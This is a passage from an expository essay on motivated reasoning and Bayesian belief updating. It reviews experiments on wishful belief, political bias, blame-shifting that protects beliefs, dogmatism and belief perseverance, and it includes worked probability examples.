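Barron gave the £10 group the payment rules in two formats. With one, the weights were 1.02 for good news and 1.12 for bad news, and with the other they were 1.14 and 1.11. These weights did not differ reliably from one another or from 1. He also checked whether optimists and pessimists were cancelling each other out, and found no sizeable group of either. People who stood to win £10 had a reason to understate their chances, as insurance against losing, so Barron measured this tendency separately and corrected for it. *Desirability and information processing* (2017) describes another experiment in which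 people showed no bias towards good news about an event they wanted but that did not reflect on them.

Money may not matter enough to people. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) asked about subjects that most people care about, such as the five-year survival rate for children with a certain leukaemia. Each participant gave a figure that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then got a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than her figure, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

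A Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from such a message. She had said the answer was as likely to be above her figure as below it, so each source was equally likely to say "higher", and the likelihood ratio is 1. Anyone who finds the good news more believable therefore shows a bias, whatever she thought about leukaemia beforehand.

Thaler collected 5,692 judgments from 1,521 people. They rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. People who began with optimistic figures were no more inclined to believe good news than pessimists were. The same method did detect bias on other topics. When told they had done better on the task than they thought, participants rated the news 8.5 points more likely to be true than when told they had done worse. They also rated news that suited their political party 5.3 points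 higher than news that didn't. The performance figure is rough because it rests on one question, but the near-zero result for good news is precise.

It is also unlikely that the good news had no effect on people's happiness. In a follow-up survey, 69% of respondents expected such news to make people happier. In another, 36% expected people to lean towards believing it and 30% expected them to lean the other way. Thaler concludes that happiness alone does not distort how people judge news. He suspects that people distort their beliefs when doing so is useful to them, for example to protect their self-image or persuade others.

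Even when the news is about oneself, the distortion can be too small to matter much. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, gave people an intelligence test and then two signals about whether they had scored in the top half. Each signal had a two-thirds chance of being right, and there was a 50% chance that the second merely repeated the first. Two matching signals should make a person suspect repetition, because a new signal would sometimes disagree with the first. For someone who initially thought either half equally likely, a match lowers the chance that the second signal was new from 50% to about 36%.

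People underestimated the chance that a second signal just repeated the first, especially when the signals were flattering. The 444 people who saw matching signals rated two good signals about 4 points more likely to be independent than two bad ones. The difference disappeared among other people, whose signals were about a random draw. It also disappeared when people only had to guess whether the second signal was new, without giving a probability.

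Bolte and Fan then looked at what people believed about their own scores. People responded 0.64 times as strongly as a Bayesian would to two good signals and 0.62 times as strongly to two bad ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bolte and Fan calculated that a distortion of this size in judging repetition could change the 0.64 by no more than about 0.03, too little for the experiment to detect. The effect could add up in everyday life, where a person may hear the same compliment from many people who all got it from one source, but the experiment did not show this.

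### A belief with a payoff

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, turned the idea of useful beliefs into a formal model. In it, a person's mind first estimates by Bayes' rule how probable each claim is. It then works out what she would gain or lose by believing each claim, both if it is true and if it is false, and selects the belief with the highest expected value:

value of believing a claim = P(true) × payoff if true + P(false) × payoff if false

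This all happens unconsciously, and the result simply seems true to her. Rigoli compares it to the wager of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain. Pascal meant this as advice, but Rigoli suggests that people already form beliefs this way.

In his example, the evidence leaves someone thinking it only 20% likely that the climate has been changing dramatically and 80% likely that the claim is a hoax. Believing in the change is worth 10 to her if it is real and 2 if it is not, so its value is

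0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

Believing that climate change is a hoax has a value of 2 for her, the same as if it gave her 2 whatever the truth. Believing in climate change has a value 1.6 higher, so she believes in it, although she has judged it improbable. In this model, that difference of 1.6 is her confidence.

| Change to the payoffs | Value of believing in climate change | Value of believing in the hoax |
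|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 more for holding whichever belief is correct | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 5 more if it is a hoax, whatever she believes | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Rewarding accuracy makes her adopt the more probable claim. Making the hoax better news raises both values equally, so the gap stays at 1.6 and her belief does not change. In this model, wanting something to be true has no effect on belief unless believing it brings a benefit. This matches Barron's result, because his participants got their £10 if the computer had chosen the right urn, whatever they believed. Rigoli assumes that payoffs have an upper limit, so that a large enough prize cannot make people believe absurdities.

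The main evidence for the model comes from judgments where one kind of error is worse than another. In a 2009 study by Adam Harris and colleagues, people estimated how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates if the child's father could put up a fence after hearing their answer than if he could do nothing. Underestimating the danger could do harm only if someone could act on the estimate. But people may have given the father a cautious figure without believing it themselves.

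The model is hard to test because nobody measures the payoffs independently. Thaler's respondents expected good news about other people to make them happier, and happiness seems like a payoff of believing it, yet their beliefs did not shift. Rigoli could reply that this payoff is small, but unless researchers can establish its size in advance, the model could fit almost any result. The enzyme tests are also hard to reconcile with the model, since ignoring a real illness is usually the worse mistake and people still doubted the unwelcome result.

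### Must identity be at stake?

Hutmacher and colleagues argue that researchers have not settled when wishes distort reasoning, how they do it, or how to prove that a wish was responsible in a given case. On how wishes distort reasoning, some psychologists follow Kunda and think a wish changes the kind of reasoning people use, such as which comparisons they make or which statistical rules they apply. Others follow Ditto and think it mainly changes how much they reason, so that they accept welcome news quickly and examine unwelcome news at length. Both could be true, and the usual experiments record people's verdicts but not how they reached them.

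Kunda thought that any preference about the outcome could be enough to bias a person's reasoning. The communication researcher Christopher Carpenter argues that the preference has to involve the person's sense of who she is. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study of coffee's dangers, for example, may be protecting part of how she sees herself as well as a small pleasure. In his view, the more central a belief is to someone's self-image, the more she will bend her reasoning to defend it.

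The null results for money and leukaemia survival, and the bias Thaler found in people's judgments of their own performance, are what we would expect if Carpenter is right. But Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments on simple learning tasks in which people favoured some outcomes although nothing about themselves was at stake. It isn't known whether the same mental process is responsible. An older experiment that Kunda describes also counts against Carpenter's view. Children who knew how many picture cards a pack contained were more likely to predict a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. Kunda suspected that the children had judged the probability correctly and that their wish to win affected only whether they treated it as high enough to bet on.

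The coffee example also shows why the question is hard to settle. After seeing the result, a researcher can count almost any preference as part of someone's identity. A fair test would measure how central a belief is to people before giving them the evidence. In Ruth's case, Carpenter's view implies that wanting to be rid of a file would have little influence on her opinion of Paul, but thinking of herself as a good judge of character could influence it a great deal once she had told her team that he was reliable.

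## How can wishful belief be told apart from ordinary disagreement?

Suppose a road safety agency reports that a lower speed limit in Ruth's town would prevent crashes. Before reading the report, Ruth and Paul both thought it 50% likely that a lower limit would work. Ruth believes the agency gets such questions right 80% of the time, so for her the report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and her estimate rises to 80%. Paul believes that politicians pressure the agency so heavily that it gets such questions right only 30% of the time. For him the ratio is 30/70, or about 0.43, and his estimate falls to 30%.

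They started in agreement, read the same report and updated perfectly, and neither wanted any particular answer, yet they are now 50 points apart. Paul moved away from the report's conclusion because he thinks the agency is wrong more often than right. If he had thought it was right half the time, he would have learned nothing from the report and stayed at 50%.

Suppose instead that Paul loves driving fast, and that he decided the agency was untrustworthy only after he saw its conclusion. His numbers could be the same. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to know how Paul would have judged the agency if it had reported that a lower limit was useless. If his distrust didn't depend on the agency's conclusion, he would have moved to 70% in favour of the limit, but if it came from his love of driving fast, he would probably have found the agency quite reliable.

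### One pattern, two explanations

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem and argue that it affects most research on climate beliefs. In the United States, Democrats tend to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change, and Republicans are much less likely to. A common explanation is that sceptics reject credible science because it contradicts what they already believe. To support this explanation, a researcher would have to show that people want to reach a particular conclusion (a directional goal) and that they process information in a way that serves that goal. Druckman and McGrath found that most studies show only that people with different opinions respond differently.

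In one study, people who were certain about global warming later chose less conservative media. They may have been looking for agreement, or for sources they considered better. Another study found that between 2010 and 2014, Democrats' support for action on climate change rose while Republicans' support fell. But the two groups may have heard different news, and each had some reason to trust its own party's politicians, who were moving apart in the same way.

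Showing everyone the same message isn't enough to tell wishful belief from ordinary disagreement. When Toby Bolsen and James Druckman told people about the scientific consensus on climate change, Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans became more convinced that humans cause it, but knowledgeable Republicans did not. They may have dismissed the message because it was unwelcome, or they may have already had little faith in climate scientists.

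Even when a message moves people's views in the opposite direction, wishful belief may not be the cause. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight appeals from a former congressman for more government action on climate change. None of the appeals raised their support, and three lowered it. Someone who thinks a speaker knows the facts but has goals opposite to hers can sensibly do the reverse of what he advises, much as Paul did with the agency.

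Druckman and McGrath claim only that these studies cannot show how common wishful reasoning is, not that it is rare. They add that people who aren't trying to reach a particular conclusion can still end up wrong. For example, a conspiracy video made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change. Telling distrust from wishful belief matters in practice, because a person who distrusts scientists might accept the same facts from someone she trusts, while a person who wants the facts to be false might not.

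Some experimenters keep a study's source and method the same and change only its conclusion, as in the capital punishment experiment, where each side preferred the study that agreed with it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call this design outcome switching. In a related design, party cues, experimenters keep the information the same and change which party endorses it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that neither design isolates political motivation, because both also change other things that affect reasoning. For example, an unwelcome conclusion is usually also surprising.

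Surprise alone can produce a double standard. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that gun control reduces crime. She reads a study that she thinks is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning right half the time. A good study would agree with her 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a worthless one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is good is therefore

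if it agrees with her: 82 / (82 + 50) = 62%

if it disagrees with her: 18 / (18 + 50) = 26%

She rates the study that matches her beliefs as more than twice as likely to be good, although the methods are identical and she has no preference about which result is true. A researcher who found this gap could easily mistake it for motivated reasoning.

### Do better reasoners polarise more?

The best-known experiment on political reasoning used outcome switching. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people disagree about scientific evidence because they can't understand it. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then read a table of results from an invented study and said what the results showed. Some people read about a skin cream, and others read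 about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One such table, from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, has these figures.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues gave half of their readers a table in which crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without (107 of 128), which supports gun control. A hasty reader sees that 223 is the largest number and concludes that gun control increases crime. The other half got the same table with the column headings swapped, so the right answer was the opposite.

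Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. In the skin cream version, people who were good with numbers did better whichever answer was right, and about 75% of the top tenth in numeracy answered correctly. In the gun ban version, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Kahan and colleagues found that people who had answered seven of the numeracy questions correctly were 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun ban version right when the answer suited their political views than when it threatened them. Among people who had answered three correctly, the gap was 25 points.

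Kahan and colleagues explained this by the consequences of being wrong. One voter's opinion about guns has practically no effect on crime, but an opinion that offends her friends and colleagues could lose her their trust. A numerate person therefore accepts the quick answer if it suits her side, and does the division only if it doesn't. The people with the enzyme tests similarly checked bad results for longer than good ones. The less numerate often got the answer wrong even when the right one would have pleased them, so people were not just giving their party's line.

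Later researchers mostly failed to find this pattern. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no real difference between Democrats and Republicans. Members of the original team replied that some of these studies used small samples of easily recruited people, who might not be typical Americans.

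Stagnaro and colleagues tried to answer this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Each person judged a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, but numeracy helped them equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the original topic, this political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance.

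Two other projects reached the same conclusion with different methods. In *Bayesian or biased*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's political beliefs after they saw new evidence with what an unbiased Bayesian would believe, and found that people who did well on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that numerate people made smaller errors overall, and that their errors were no more slanted towards their own opinions than those of less numerate people.

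The claim that better reasoners are more biased therefore has little experimental support left. Surveys still show that Americans who know more science are more divided about climate change and nuclear power, but this could be another case of the equivalence problem. People who know more science may also know more about what the experts and politicians they trust have said.

The 9.3-point gap is harder to dismiss, because a reader's prior beliefs about guns should not affect how she reads a table. They could still affect how carefully she checks, since she has less reason to look again at a quick answer that fits them. When Stagnaro and colleagues also accounted for people's prior beliefs about the topic, the political gap was 8.1 points. They conclude that some kind of motivated processing is involved. But they measured those beliefs only roughly, and they used the design that Tappin and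 Rand had criticised three years earlier.

### A message that should teach nothing

The woman who was 90% sure about gun control had good reason to doubt a study that surprised her. If she had been exactly 50% sure, both results would have surprised her equally, and she would have had no reason to rate them differently. Thaler (2022) used this in *The Fake News Effect* to remove the effect of prior beliefs from political questions.

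The design is the one he later used for leukaemia survival, in which a person learns nothing about a source by hearing that the truth lies above or below her own midpoint guess. One question told people that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. A Republican who finds the message "higher" more believable, or a Democrat who finds "lower" more believable, is showing a bias, whatever they had thought about crime under Obama. (The true figure was 53.)

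Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with people recruited online, and analysed the answers of 987 who passed his checks. They answered nine political questions, on subjects such as racial discrimination, refugees and guns, and earned more if their judgments were accurate. People rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, roughly 62% against 53%. The gap was clear on eight of the nine questions and larger among strong partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people seem to have trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. Thaler repeated the study a year later with new people and got the same result.

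As a side effect, people trusted the false messages 6 points more than the true ones. Their original guesses tended to be wrong in the direction their party would like, so the true messages were often unwelcome.

The test depends on people reporting their real midpoint. Suppose a Republican writes 54 for the murder rate in 2016 but, on reflection, thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the true figure is higher. By Bayes' rule, she should then rate "higher" 54.5% likely to be true and "lower" 45.5% likely, which accounts for the whole 9-point gap. Errors this small could produce the gap if most people made them and always in the direction less favorable to their own party. Thaler acknowledges that people may answer hastily at first and move towards their real, more partisan belief when the second screen makes them think again. He found that they spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome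 ones, which is some evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

People might also have been cheering for their side without believing what they said. Thaler asked half of them to guess the answer again after reading the message. Someone who was only cheering would have given a partisan figure the first time and had no reason to move further. But people were more likely to follow a message if it suited their party. Cheering may also be less common in surveys than many researchers thought. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Matthew Graham found signs that Democrats and Republicans sincerely disagreed about the economy after the 2024 election.

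Thaler's experiment isolates a bias in an artificial setting. Real news doesn't come from a source that is always right or always wrong, and it doesn't tell readers whether the truth is above or below their own guess. The experiment is therefore a weaker guide to how much the bias affects people reading a newspaper.

### The order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning*, looked for a test that would work with ordinary political information. They used the fact that the order of evidence doesn't affect a Bayesian's conclusion, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order.

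If a wishful reader learns that her party supports a proposal before she reads an argument against it, she may skim the argument because it is unwelcome. If she reads the argument first, she doesn't yet know that it is unwelcome. Her party's endorsement should therefore affect her final opinion more when it comes first.

In the first of Little and Nunnari's two studies, 1,500 Americans judged six real proposals from recent state ballots, such as Colorado's 2024 plan to let voters rank the candidates. The researchers picked proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so that they could truthfully show one person two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and another person the reverse. Everyone also read a short argument for or against the proposal, either before or after the endorsements.

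People said they were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the proposal when their own party endorsed it than when the other party did. They were between 5 and 6 points more likely to vote for it when given an argument in favour rather than one against. They also rated an argument about 10 points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale, when it matched their earlier opinion. Researchers have often taken results like these as signs of motivated reasoning. But the order of the information made little difference. The endorsement's effect was 0.8 points smaller when it came first, and the data rule out an increase of more than 1 point from putting it first. People also did not reliably remember welcome arguments better than unwelcome ones.

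In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned another 1,500 people to argue in writing for or against a proposal, with a possible bonus for being persuasive. Some learned their side before they read four short pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. People who argued for the proposal were more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. This time the order mattered, as the gap was about 12 points among those who learned their side before reading and about 7 points among those who learned it afterwards. A rough, unplanned analysis suggests that about half of the extra 5 points built up while people were reading.

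The first study's null result has limits. The proposals could not already be associated with either party, so few participants are likely to have felt strongly about them, whereas Thaler asked about race, guns and refugees. The test also assumes that people don't reinterpret an argument after learning which side their party is on. If they do, their wishes would affect their opinions equally in both orders, and the experiment would miss the effect. And as Little and Nunnari point out, no experiment of this kind could detect a wish that shaped only a person's prior beliefs, because she would then update just like a Bayesian with those beliefs.

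The second study shows that a goal can change how people take in information, but the goal was to win a bonus, which is different from wanting the proposal to be good. It is sensible for a person who has to write a speech to look for points she can use. She makes a mistake later if she treats the points she noticed as a fair sample, as the players in Enke's game did with the visible numbers. The result is probably not due to the order of the information, which can affect memory without any motive because people tend to remember the first and last items in a list. The first study used much the same procedure and found no effect.

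The most direct test would change a person's wish without changing her information. Merola tried this with more than 2,000 Americans in *What Shapes Political Information Processing*. They answered a survey, and about a week later he told most of them, falsely, that they had done well or badly, or that their answers were similar to or different from other people's. He wanted to change how much they needed to feel good about themselves or to belong before they played a game in which they learned political facts. But people who are told they did badly also have a reason to trust their own judgment less, so even this design may not completely separate wishes from information.

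### How large the wishful part is

Thaler's 9 points are the best estimate for subjects that people care about. The earlier figure from his larger sample, which also judged news about leukaemia, was 5.3 points, so a range of 5 to 9 seems reasonable. At 9 points, a person who should give a welcome and an unwelcome message 50% each gives them about 54.5% and 45.5%. Her wish has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, while Ruth's report from the road safety agency had a ratio of 4. Differences in trust can easily drive two people 50 points apart over one report, which a wish of this size could not do.

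Small biases can add up, however. If the same person judged ten such messages on one question and leaned towards her party each time, the ratios would multiply to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, taking her from 50% to 86% without any real evidence. Nobody has shown that people do this for ten messages in a row, and real evidence would normally pull her back. Thaler expects that partisans who receive precise information will become less polarised.

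The size of the bias also depends more on the situation than on the person. In Thaler's data, age, sex, education and income made little difference once he accounted for party. A 2022 experiment by Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who rechecked it. Little and Nunnari found a clear effect only when people had to argue. They speculate that politicians and activists may be more biased than ordinary voters because they spend so much time defending positions. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) also concludes that earlier research as a whole does not justify the claim that partisan bias is pervasive or inevitable.

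People may be less able to believe what they wish when the evidence is very clear. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, studied Partygate, the British scandal over gatherings in government buildings during the pandemic. A video about it became public unexpectedly during a national survey, so Onishi could compare people who answered before and after. Even among supporters of the governing party, those who answered afterwards rated the government's performance lower. Onishi attributes this to strong evidence of serious misconduct and to how obvious it was which party was responsible. The drop shows that loyalty did not cancel the effect of the evidence, but these supporters may still have been biased, since a neutral person might have lowered her rating further.

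## Why do some beliefs survive evidence against them?

The Partygate video lowered the government's ratings even among its own supporters, but some beliefs last for years despite growing evidence against them. The simplest explanation is that people hold these beliefs with a prior of exactly 0 or 1. No evidence can raise a prior of 0, and a prior of 1 is just as fixed because it gives the opposite claim a prior of 0.

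Evidence can weaken a very strong belief but not one held with complete certainty. Someone who is 99.9999% sure of a claim holds it at odds of about a million to one. Six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more probable if the claim is false, would bring her down to even odds. Someone who began at 100% would still be at 100% after six thousand such pieces. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

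It is hard to know whether anybody has a prior of exactly 1, since people who say they are completely certain may only mean that they are very sure. But a belief can survive contrary evidence without such a prior, because the person who holds it can often blame something other than the belief.

### Shifting the blame

Suppose a woman is 95% sure of a creed which teaches that the statue in her shrine weeps on a certain day each year. Visitors watch the statue all that day and report that it stayed dry. Before hearing this, she thought it 60% likely that such observers were reliable, whether or not the creed was true. The creed and the observers can't both be right. Assume the report is equally likely under the other three combinations of a true or false creed and reliable or unreliable observers.

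| Creed | Observers | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 57% | 0% |
| True | Unreliable | 38% | 88% |
| False | Reliable | 3% | 7% |
| False | Unreliable | 2% | 5% |

The report rules out the first row, and the other three, which add up to 43%, grow in proportion until they add up to 100%:

creed after the report = 38 / 43 ≈ 88%

trust in the observers after the report = 3 / 43 ≈ 7%

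Her confidence in the creed has fallen by 7 points and her confidence in the observers by 53. She has followed Bayes' rule exactly, and her calculation doesn't depend on wanting the creed to be true. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses this kind of calculation, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, to argue that people can rationally hold on to a belief after evidence seems to refute it. He doesn't deny that motivated reasoning exists, but claims that a belief's survival is not enough to prove that people reasoned this way.

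If the same visitors return a year later and again see no tears, her belief in the creed doesn't move, because their first report already ruled out the possibility that the creed is true and they are reliable. But each report of no tears from a new group, which she trusts at 60% independently of the others, would multiply the odds on the creed by 0.4. A second group would lower her belief from 88% to 75%, a third to 55% and a fourth to 33%. Enough independent reports will therefore overturn a belief that starts at 95%, unless she decides that outsiders in general are unreliable. In that case a new group's report has no more effect than a repeat from the first group.

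Scientists also protect theories in this way, sometimes with good results. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and doubted the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died believing in it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

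Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times. The physicist Pierre Duhem explained why such cases are hard to judge in advance. An experiment always tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists should judge a series of repairs to a theory by whether it leads to new predictions, some of which come true. The Neptune hypothesis passed that test, but an excuse that predicts nothing new, such as "the visitors were unreliable", can't.

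The calculation assumes that the excuse explains the evidence perfectly, a weakness Gershman acknowledges. Suppose unreliable visitors would report a dry statue only a tenth as often as reliable visitors who saw one, perhaps because most careless visitors would go along with the crowd. The same report then lowers belief in the creed from 95% to 54%, and trust in the observers falls only to 43%. A belief is well protected only if its holder can find an excuse that makes the contrary evidence unsurprising.

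Gershman argues that people tend to look for excuses when evidence contradicts their beliefs. In one experiment he describes, four-year-olds saw a cause that produced its effect only some of the time. They inferred that something hidden was getting in the way, rather than putting the failures down to chance. Adults also seem to prefer explanations with a few causes that work every time. This preference helps people build stable theories from little evidence, but Gershman accepts that it sometimes leads them to preposterous beliefs.

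All this shows how a rational person could keep a belief, but not that people keep their beliefs for this reason. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks that Bayesian accounts describe belief change badly, and that people take in and revise beliefs through something more like a "psychological immune system", which protects their view of themselves. As with Paul and the road safety agency, the test is how much the woman would have trusted the same visitors if they had reported tears.

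### If I know something, may I ignore the evidence against it?

In a 1972 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about people who are right. Suppose Ruth knows that Paul returned the confidential file on Friday, because he put it in her hands. If she knows it, it is true. Evidence against a true claim is misleading, so she can work out that any evidence against this one will be misleading. It seems sensible to ignore evidence she knows is misleading, which would let her ignore anything that suggests Paul kept the file.

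Each step looks harmless, but the conclusion would let anyone who knows something ignore evidence against it. People who only think they know it would do the same, since they can't tell the difference.

The best-known reply, given by Gilbert Harman in 1973, is that a person can lose knowledge by learning more. Suppose that on Monday the archive's log lists the file as missing, and a colleague says that Paul handed Ruth a different folder in the same cover. On Friday Ruth knew that such evidence would be misleading, but once she has it, she may no longer know that Paul returned the file. If she doesn't, she no longer knows that the log is wrong either, so she isn't justified in ignoring it.

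Roy Sorensen made a related point in the 1980s about the sentence "if the log lists the file as missing, the log is wrong". Ruth can have good reason to believe it on Friday, but only because she doesn't expect the log to list the file as missing. When she learns that it does, she loses that reason, so she can never use the sentence to dismiss the log.

These replies leave a gap, which Kripke had noticed. Ruth could decide on Friday, while she still knows where the file is, never to open the log. One answer is that she can know where the file is without being certain. If she is 99% sure, a glance at the log might still correct a serious mistake, and the mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to choose worse by looking at free evidence first. Philosophers who think knowledge requires a probability of 1 can't use this answer. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has suggested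 instead that refusing to look is a bad policy even when the person happens to be right, because the same policy would keep her wrong on other occasions.

Gathering and examining evidence usually takes time and effort. A physicist who throws away the tenth letter this month about a perpetual motion machine isn't being dogmatic, because she has a good idea of what it contains and better uses for her time.

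### The closed mind

Some people may be more inclined than others to stop looking for evidence. The psychologist Milton Rokeach developed this idea in the 1950s and set it out in *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960). Earlier researchers had studied the authoritarian personality mainly on the political right. Rokeach thought that a communist, a priest or a psychoanalyst could be just as rigid, so he tried to describe how people hold beliefs, whatever the beliefs are. In his account, an open-minded person can judge information on its merits, apart from who supplied it and what pressures or rewards come with it, while a closed-minded person doesn't separate a claim from the authority behind it.

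Rokeach measured dogmatism by asking people how strongly they agreed with a list of statements. Agreement always counted as dogmatic, so someone who tends to agree with any statement on a questionnaire would score high. Bob Altemeyer later wrote a scale that also includes statements for which disagreement counts as dogmatic. One item is about whether any discovery could change the person's mind about the things that matter most in life, which is close to the definition of dogma used here. But people are describing themselves, and someone who says nothing could change her mind may be wrong.

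*Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020) compared such answers with people's behavior. The researchers gave 370 Americans a task in which nobody could have a stake or an opinion. Participants saw two boxes of flickering dots and said which had more dots and how sure they were. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right a little over 70% of the time. Participants could then pay to see a clearer version before giving a final answer.

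Participants earned 100 points for a correct final answer and gave up 5 or 20 points to take a second look. The look was therefore worth taking if it raised their chance of being right by more than 5 or 20 percentage points. Someone who is already 97% sure can't gain that much, but someone who is guessing can, so it makes sense to look again when unsure, as most participants did.

More dogmatic participants bought the second look less often, although they were no more accurate or confident in their first answers. They behaved like everyone else when they were confident, but bought the second look less often when they were unsure. As a result, their final answers were less accurate and they earned less money. A second sample of 364 people showed the same pattern.

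The differences were small. In the two samples combined, how often people looked again accounted for about 1.2% of the variation in dogmatism. If people were split into two halves by dogmatism, roughly 46% of the more dogmatic half and 54% of the less dogmatic half would search more than the typical person. Schulz called the differences "subtle" in Medical Xpress' *Dogmatic people seek less information even when uncertain* (2020). The second look was also guaranteed to help, which is seldom true of a second news article. When later sources are worse than the first, it can be wise to stop looking even when unsure.

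Schulz and colleagues found higher dogmatism at both political extremes, especially on the far right. The belief that one's own policies are better than other people's was also strongest at the extremes, but more so on the far left. Neither political position nor this sense of superiority reliably predicted how much people searched for information. Harris (2021) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, in which left and right were equally convinced of their superiority but conservatives scored higher on dogmatism.

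A person who feels sure when she is wrong will not look again either. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018) studied this with the dots in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*. They paid 381 people to report their confidence as accurately as possible, and measured how well each person's confidence separated her right answers from her wrong ones, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. A person who is right 80% of the time and 80% confident in every answer has little of it, because she is as confident in her mistakes as in her correct answers.

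People who scored higher on a combination of dogmatism and intolerance of opposing views were as good at judging the dots as others and, on average, about as confident. But their confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because they stayed too confident in their mistakes. In another part of the experiment, everyone saw more dots after answering. Dogmatic people gained confidence like everyone else when their first answer was right, but lost less when it was wrong. The results held in a second sample of 417 people, and each effect again explained only about 1% of the differences between people.

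Later tests support the finding on search better than the finding on self-monitoring. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* (2022) used a different task, where people chose how many samples to draw, and more dogmatic people again drew fewer. Geiser's *Investigating the relationship between meta-Cognition and Political Extremism* (2026) compared politically moderate and more extreme people on a task with moving dots. The more extreme group was more confident, but no worse at telling its mistakes from its correct answers and no less willing to change its mind. However, a study with only 57 participants, like this one, would usually miss an effect of the size Rollwage and colleagues reported.

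*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* had 500 participants judge news stories instead of dots. How well they could tell when they were right did not depend on their party or on how loyal they were to it. This is some evidence against a link between partisanship and poor self-monitoring, but strong partisans are not necessarily dogmatic.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* (Bowes, 2025) reports two large American studies that tested belief change. The researchers disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or neither are more rigid, but they agreed on the design in advance. Conservatives and extremists both tended to revise their beliefs slightly less after seeing evidence, but the links were very weak and not always present. A person's politics is therefore a poor guide to how she will respond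 to a particular piece of evidence.

No one can rely entirely on their confidence. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which French participants judged whether headlines on contentious topics were true. They were more willing to pay for a check when they felt unsure, as in the dots task. But their confidence had little to do with their accuracy, which means many would have skipped the check when they needed it.

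### When the evidence is withdrawn

Beliefs can persist after the evidence that produced them is discredited. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them fake scores as they went along, having decided in advance who would appear to succeed. The researchers then explained to the students that the scores had nothing to do with their answers. Students who had apparently succeeded still thought they were better than average at the task, and those who had apparently failed still thought they were worse.

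By Bayes' rule, the explanation that the scores were fake should have cancelled their effect completely. If a good score had tripled the odds that a student was talented, learning that it was fake should have divided those odds by three.

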